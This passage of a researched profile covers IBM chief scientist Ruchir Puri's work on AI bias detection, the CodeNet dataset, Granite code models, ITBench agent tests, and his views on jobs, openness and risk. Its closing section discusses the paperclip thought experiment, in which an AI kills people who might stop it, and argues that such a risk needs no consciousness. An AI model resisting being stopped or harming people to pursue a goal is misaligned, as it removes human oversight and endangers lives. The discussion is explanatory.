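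In "hidden bias", the company has no record of the attribute. For instance, a bank's model might disadvantage people with a certain first language, although the bank never asks about language. The software works out what kind of information each column of the model's data contains. If it finds postcodes, it can search the web for the main languages spoken in each area and check whether language correlates with the decisions.

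A correlation is only a reason to investigate. Loan approvals might correlate with gender because of a difference in income, and the main language in an applicant's area may not be their own. The patent therefore describes further tests of how much an attribute contributes to bias, and ways to revise the model. Its title includes the word "correction", but its legal claims cover only finding and ranking the attributes.

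### Did this work reach a product?

IBM very probably used the paper's method in Watson OpenScale, its product for monitoring AI models in use. *Reviewing results from a Fairness evaluation*, a page of OpenScale's documentation, describes almost the same procedure. OpenScale trains a second model to predict where the customer's model will be biased, changes the protected attribute in those cases and returns the original model's new decision. Unlike the paper's method, OpenScale's hourly check changes the attribute both from minority to majority and from majority to minority.

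The documentation doesn't cite the paper, but Bhide co-wrote both the paper and the patent, and his IBM profile, *Manish Bhide*, lists him as OpenScale's chief architect. Varshney (2026), who also co-wrote the paper, lists in his CV a 2018 IBM award for research contributions to "Trust and Transparency for AI on the IBM Cloud".

The link between the patent and OpenScale is weaker. IBM's *Configuring fairness evaluations for indirect bias in Watson OpenScale* describes a feature that checks attributes the model does not use, as in the patent's transitive bias. But customers must supply those attributes, with more than 4,000 records, and OpenScale looks for correlations with the model's inputs, while the patent's method looks for correlations with the model's decisions. The page does not mention searching the web for attributes the customer lacks, so the product probably uses at most part of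 the patent's idea.

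## What has he done and argued as chief scientist of IBM Research?

As chief scientist, Puri helps set the technical direction of IBM Research, but its director, Jay Gambetta, who is known for his work in quantum computing, runs it. In *IBM Names New Director of IBM Research*, IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna (2025), told staff that Gambetta would take over on 1 October 2025 and report to him.

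In Foreign Press USA's *Foreign Press in Conversation with IBM Chief Scientist Dr. Ruchir Puri*, an undated interview that was online by May 2026, Puri described his role. He develops a technical strategy for all of IBM as well as its laboratories, builds agreement on it and helps the teams carry it out. He also spends time with chief scientists and academics elsewhere. He thinks his experience at almost every level of computing, from silicon to AI agents, helps because he can argue with specialists about the details.

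IBM Research does not describe the duties of his other post, vice president of IBM Technology and Technical Community. The title suggests that he is responsible for technical staff across the company, which would fit the company-wide role he described.

In June 2026 IBM Research hired Subhash Khot as a senior mathematician, and he kept his professorship at New York University. Khot is known for the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns optimization problems that may be too hard to solve even approximately. Puri welcomed him because, he said, future computing will depend on "deep algorithmic and mathematical ideas" (New India Abroad, 2026). Gambetta presented the appointment as an investment in theory and said more would follow. Neither Puri nor Gambetta said who had recruited Khot.

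### CodeNet

In this period, Puri has mainly researched AI that works with software. Like his work on chips, this research aims to automate what engineers do by hand. Large companies depend on old code that many people wrote over decades, and they need to repair it or move it to newer languages.

Puri, Kung and colleagues (2021) released *CodeNet*, a dataset for training and testing AI on such tasks. Puri is the first of the paper's 17 authors. The dataset holds 13.9 million programs, about 500 million lines of code, in 55 programming languages. But C++ makes up 57 percent of the programs, and six languages make up 95 percent. The programs come from AIZU and AtCoder, two websites that set programming problems and test the answers automatically.

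About 54 percent of the programs passed the websites' tests. The others are labeled with what went wrong, such as a wrong answer or too much memory use, so researchers can use them to train an AI to predict errors. Many people solved the same problem in different programming languages, so researchers can also use the matching programs to study translating code between languages. For 98.5 percent of the programs, the dataset includes a sample input and the correct output, which lets researchers test whether a program still works after they change it.

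The team also looked for near-copies, which can make an AI seem better than it is. If one copy is in the training data and another is in the test, the model may only have to remember the answer. To find them, the team broke each program into tokens, the words and symbols of the language, and calculated

similarity = tokens that both programs contain ÷ tokens that either program contains

The threshold for a near-copy was 0.9, or 0.8 when repeated tokens were counted separately. By the paper's own figures, CodeNet was almost six times as large as a dataset from Google's Code Jam contests (13.9 million programs against 2.43 million), though the paper describes it as about ten times as large.

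In the main baseline experiment, a model read a program and had to identify which problem it solved.

| What the model used | Java, 250 problems | Python, 800 problems | C++, 1,000 problems | C++, 1,400 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency of keywords and operators | 71.0% | 67.8% | 68.3% | 64.5% |
| The same tokens in their original order | 89.5% | 87.5% | 94.0% | 93.7% |
| The text, read by C-BERT, a language model trained on C code | 97.4% | 97.1% | 93.8% | 91.8% |
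| The program's grammatical structure | 92.8% | 94.5% | 96.6% | 96.4% |

Even classifying programs by keyword frequency was far more accurate than random guessing, which would be right 0.07 percent of the time on the 1,400 C++ problems. C-BERT did worse on C++ than on Java or Python, even though C++ is closely related to the C code it was trained on. The team suspected that C++ programmers paste the same constants and data structures into all their answers, which makes unrelated programs look alike.

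Another experiment tested whether training on CodeNet helped with programs from elsewhere. On a third dataset, a model trained on CodeNet scored 12 percent higher than one trained on Code Jam programs, even though the Code Jam model had scored 10 percent higher on its own validation data. This supports the team's care over near-copies, but other differences between the datasets could also explain the result.

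None of the baseline experiments asked an AI to translate a program or write one from scratch. CodeNet's programs were also a poor match for the corporate software that motivated the project. Each is a single file, usually with one function, and solves a problem at high-school or early college level. Puri and his co-authors acknowledged this limit. CodeNet was good for comparing methods, but a model could not learn from it how to modernize a bank's systems.

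Puri told Foreign Press USA that he had predicted as early as 2021 that AI would totally disrupt software engineering. CodeNet confirms that he was working on the subject by then, though its introduction is more guarded, describing the code that AI models sometimes produced as "surprisingly plausible".

### Code models and agents

Three years later, *Granite Code Models* (Mishra, Stallone and colleagues, 2024) presented a family of IBM language models that write, fix and explain code. Puri is one of the paper's two corresponding authors and the only person who also worked on the CodeNet paper. The two papers share a sentence about software being "woven into the fabric" of society. The projects have more in common in purpose than in data, because the Granite team took its training code mainly from public collections other than CodeNet.

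The models have between 3 billion and 34 billion parameters and were trained on code in 116 programming languages. Training began with code alone and then moved to a mixture of 80 percent code and 20 percent text. It gave equal weight to two tasks, predicting the next token and filling a gap in the middle of a program. The second task is useful because programmers often add code to existing files.

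The team built the largest model from a partly trained smaller one with 52 layers. They copied it, removed the last eight layers of the original and the first eight of the copy, and joined the rest into a model with 88 layers. Its performance dropped slightly at first but recovered quickly with more training.

On a 2024 test of writing, fixing and explaining code, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 33.2 percent, against 21.3 percent for CodeGemma, a Google model of similar size. Those scores are now dated, but the business argument has lasted better. Mishra and colleagues pointed out that very large models are expensive to run, and that companies hesitate to use a model when they don't know what data it was trained on or when its licence restricts them. They therefore trained only on code with permissive licences and released the models under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that allows commercial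 use.

Puri's later work in this area includes agents, AI systems that plan a task, use other software to do it and check the results. *ITBench* (Jha et al., 2025), which lists Puri as its last author, tested agents on 102 realistic problems in running a company's computer systems. The agents solved 11.4 percent of the problems in keeping services running, 25.2 percent in security and compliance, and 25.8 percent in managing computing costs. "When you make mistakes, you pay the price," said Daby Sow, a co-author, explaining in IBM Research's *AI agents have the potential to revolutionize work* why reliability matters here.

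The testing company Artificial Analysis worked with IBM on a 2026 version, starting with service failures. An agent has to find the cause of a failure by reading logs and tracing dependencies between parts of the system. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 47 percent. This is a large rise from 11.4 percent, but only a rough measure of progress because the two versions are not identical.

Puri has also cited IBM's own coding agent, which is in daily use. He told Foreign Press USA that IBM had given it to 60,000 developers and that their productivity had risen by 45 percent. He did not explain how IBM measured the increase.

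### "Useful" AI and smaller models

In interviews, Puri contrasts what he calls "artificial useful intelligence" (AUI) with artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can match people at most mental work. In the June podcast *Introducing "AUI"*, Wilser (2025) summarizes Puri's measure of usefulness as a combination of quality and cost.

He told Foreign Press USA that the most advanced models "do an amazing job" but that only 5 to 10 percent of business uses need such deep reasoning. He said smaller models built for a particular field could handle the rest more cheaply. He also compared a product that doesn't work to a car that doesn't drive, and said quality still comes first.

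He often adds that the brain runs on about 20 watts, while one board of graphics processors uses 1,200. In The Deep View's *AGI might have an efficiency problem*, an interview from about late 2025, he said that AGI would need tens or hundreds of such boards. The comparison is less helpful than it looks because watts measure power, not the energy needed to finish a task, and a computer may finish in seconds what takes a person hours. His cost argument works without the comparison, because a company has no reason to pay for a large model if a small one does the job as well.

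But the small model will often do worse. Puri gave no source for the figure of 5 to 10 percent. On the 2026 version of ITBench, even the best model scored below half, so a company with that kind of work would want the most capable model it could get. Someone also has to adapt and test each specialized model.

Muller (2025) reports in *Artificial Useful Intelligence* that Puri considers AGI a distraction from practical uses. But Puri told The Deep View that work towards AGI improves reasoning and memory in AI, and that this also benefits specialized models.

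IBM has a commercial interest in his argument because it develops Granite and sells tools for managing AI. According to SiliconANGLE's *Arvind Krishna AMA at IBM Think 2026* (2026), Krishna expects AI models to become interchangeable, with more of the value going to the platforms that connect and govern them. Millward (2026), in *In The Age Of AI, ‘Who Do You Want To Trust?’*, put IBM's AI business at more than $4 billion in annual recurring revenue early in the year.

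### Trust and the limits of agents

Puri argues that a company can trust an AI system only if it is consistent. He told Foreign Press USA that a model may give different answers when the same question is worded differently, which makes it hard to build into a business process. He also wants models to indicate when their answers are uncertain. If a model gives 100 answers, each with 80 percent confidence, about 80 should be right.

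He also recommends guardrails, which check for problems such as bias or made-up answers. He thinks each company should choose its own, because "what is responsible in one use case is irresponsible in another".

These are sensible requirements, but a consistent model can still be wrong. A loan model might refuse a woman every time because of her sex, which is the kind of problem his earlier paper on bias was meant to correct. And if companies alone choose the guardrails, loan applicants have no say in the choice.

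Reliability is harder for agents because they work in many steps. In a February 2025 podcast, The Deep View's *The state of AI with IBM's Chief Scientist* (2025), Puri gave the host, Ian Krietzberg, the example of an agent that gets each step right with a probability of 0.94. If the steps are independent and nothing corrects the mistakes, then

chance of getting every step right = 0.94ⁿ

where n is the number of steps. That is 54 percent for ten steps and 29 percent for twenty.

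His solution is to check the work at each stage and send it back if it fails. For example, a compiler can reject code with syntax errors. He therefore expected agents to succeed first in fields with reliable checks, such as software engineering. The ITBench results fit this reasoning, because a compiler can't confirm that an agent has found the cause of a service failure.

By the time he spoke to Foreign Press USA, Puri thought companies could use AI with monitoring and guardrails, although they had to piece together several tools to do it. He was much less confident about the security and oversight of independent agents that work with other agents, saying "we are not there yet at all".

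### Jobs

Puri told Foreign Press USA that warnings about mass job losses were largely "fear mongering". He rejected a prediction that AI would eliminate 80 percent of entry-level jobs and expected a "golden era" instead. He argued that as AI spreads to every industry, companies will need engineers to build agents and connect them to old systems and scattered data. He had made a similar case to Krietzberg in 2025, saying that an agent "doesn't create itself".

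That last point is now much weaker. *Singularity-Bench*, a November 2026 test of how well AI agents can build AI systems, reports that the best agent, Claude Code with Opus 5.5, matched or beat human-built systems on all six tasks. The other ten agents did much worse on average, and the tasks were smaller than a real research programme. Even so, companies may soon not need many people to build agents. Puri's point about old systems and scattered data holds up better, because much of that work depends on knowing how a particular company operates.

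The number of jobs also depends on how much more work companies want done. If IBM's developers really are 45 percent more productive, the same work needs about 31 percent fewer of them, and demand for software would have to rise by 45 percent to keep their number steady. Puri says that "small is the new big", meaning that small teams can now do what once took large ones. According to Millward, Krishna says customers need help with goals that include doing the same work with fewer people.

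Puri is optimistic because automation has historically created more opportunities overall. Those gains do not help everyone who loses a job, and he acknowledged to Krietzberg that transitions "can be hard". Speaking only for himself, he also said that a society where people received an income without working seemed strange to him, because work is fulfilling.

### Quantum computing

Puri told Foreign Press USA that quantum computers could have their breakthrough around 2029. Quantum computers store information in qubits, which can represent combinations of 0 and 1, and they may be able to simulate molecules that ordinary computers cannot. He imagines AI proposing new materials and quantum computers testing them, then feeding the results back to the AI. Today's quantum computers make too many errors to do this.

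IBM (2026) announced in November that its next Nighthawk processor would perform 10,000 operations accurately across 520 qubits, and that it planned to pass 1,000 qubits in 2027. These are plans by a company that makes the machines, and adding qubits will not by itself solve the problem of errors. More urgently, Puri wants companies to start replacing encryption that a future quantum computer could break.

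### Openness, regulation and long-term risk

In RedMonk's *The Intersection of Open Source and AI*, a May 2024 interview, Puri said that an AI model with a "boutique license" written by its owner was not really open. He preferred a well-known licence such as Apache 2.0, along with information about the training data. Outside researchers could then improve the model, and a company could add its own data to a private copy. He also promoted InstructLab, a system IBM and Red Hat had released for teaching models new skills from a few examples, so that a company's experts could train a model without being AI specialists.

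In February 2025, he told Krietzberg that openness also makes AI safer. He argued that outsiders can audit an open model and that openness keeps a small group of companies or governments from controlling the technology. He presented this as IBM's position as well as his own. IBM (2026) made a related argument in April, after Anthropic's Mythos model appeared, but that was a company statement and not his.

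Openness carries a safety risk that his argument leaves out. A developer can fix or switch off a model that it runs on its own servers. Once people have downloaded the weights, nobody can recall them, and a user can train the safeguards away. A model can also be available to download without anyone understanding how it will behave. Puri did tell Krietzberg that openness was "necessary but not sufficient", and that governments, industry and academia should work together on guardrails and auditing. He does not appear to have taken a public position on any particular AI law.

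Krietzberg also asked him about existential risk, the possibility that advanced AI could escape human control and destroy humanity. "Definitely we are not in the camp of existential risk," Puri replied. He argued that an AI would have to be conscious to pose such a threat, and that language models still only predict the next token.

Neither reason rebuts the usual argument for concern. Krietzberg had mentioned a thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips kills people because they might stop it. That AI needs a goal and the ability to pursue it, but it doesn't need feelings or awareness. IBM's Deep Blue computer did not have to be conscious to beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. Predicting tokens doesn't limit a model much either, since Puri himself had just explained how language models can plan, use tools and revise their work as agents.

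When The Deep View asked him in late 2025 about the risks of pursuing AGI, he talked about bias and the need for guardrails. He does not seem to have publicly explained why an AI without consciousness could not cause a catastrophe.
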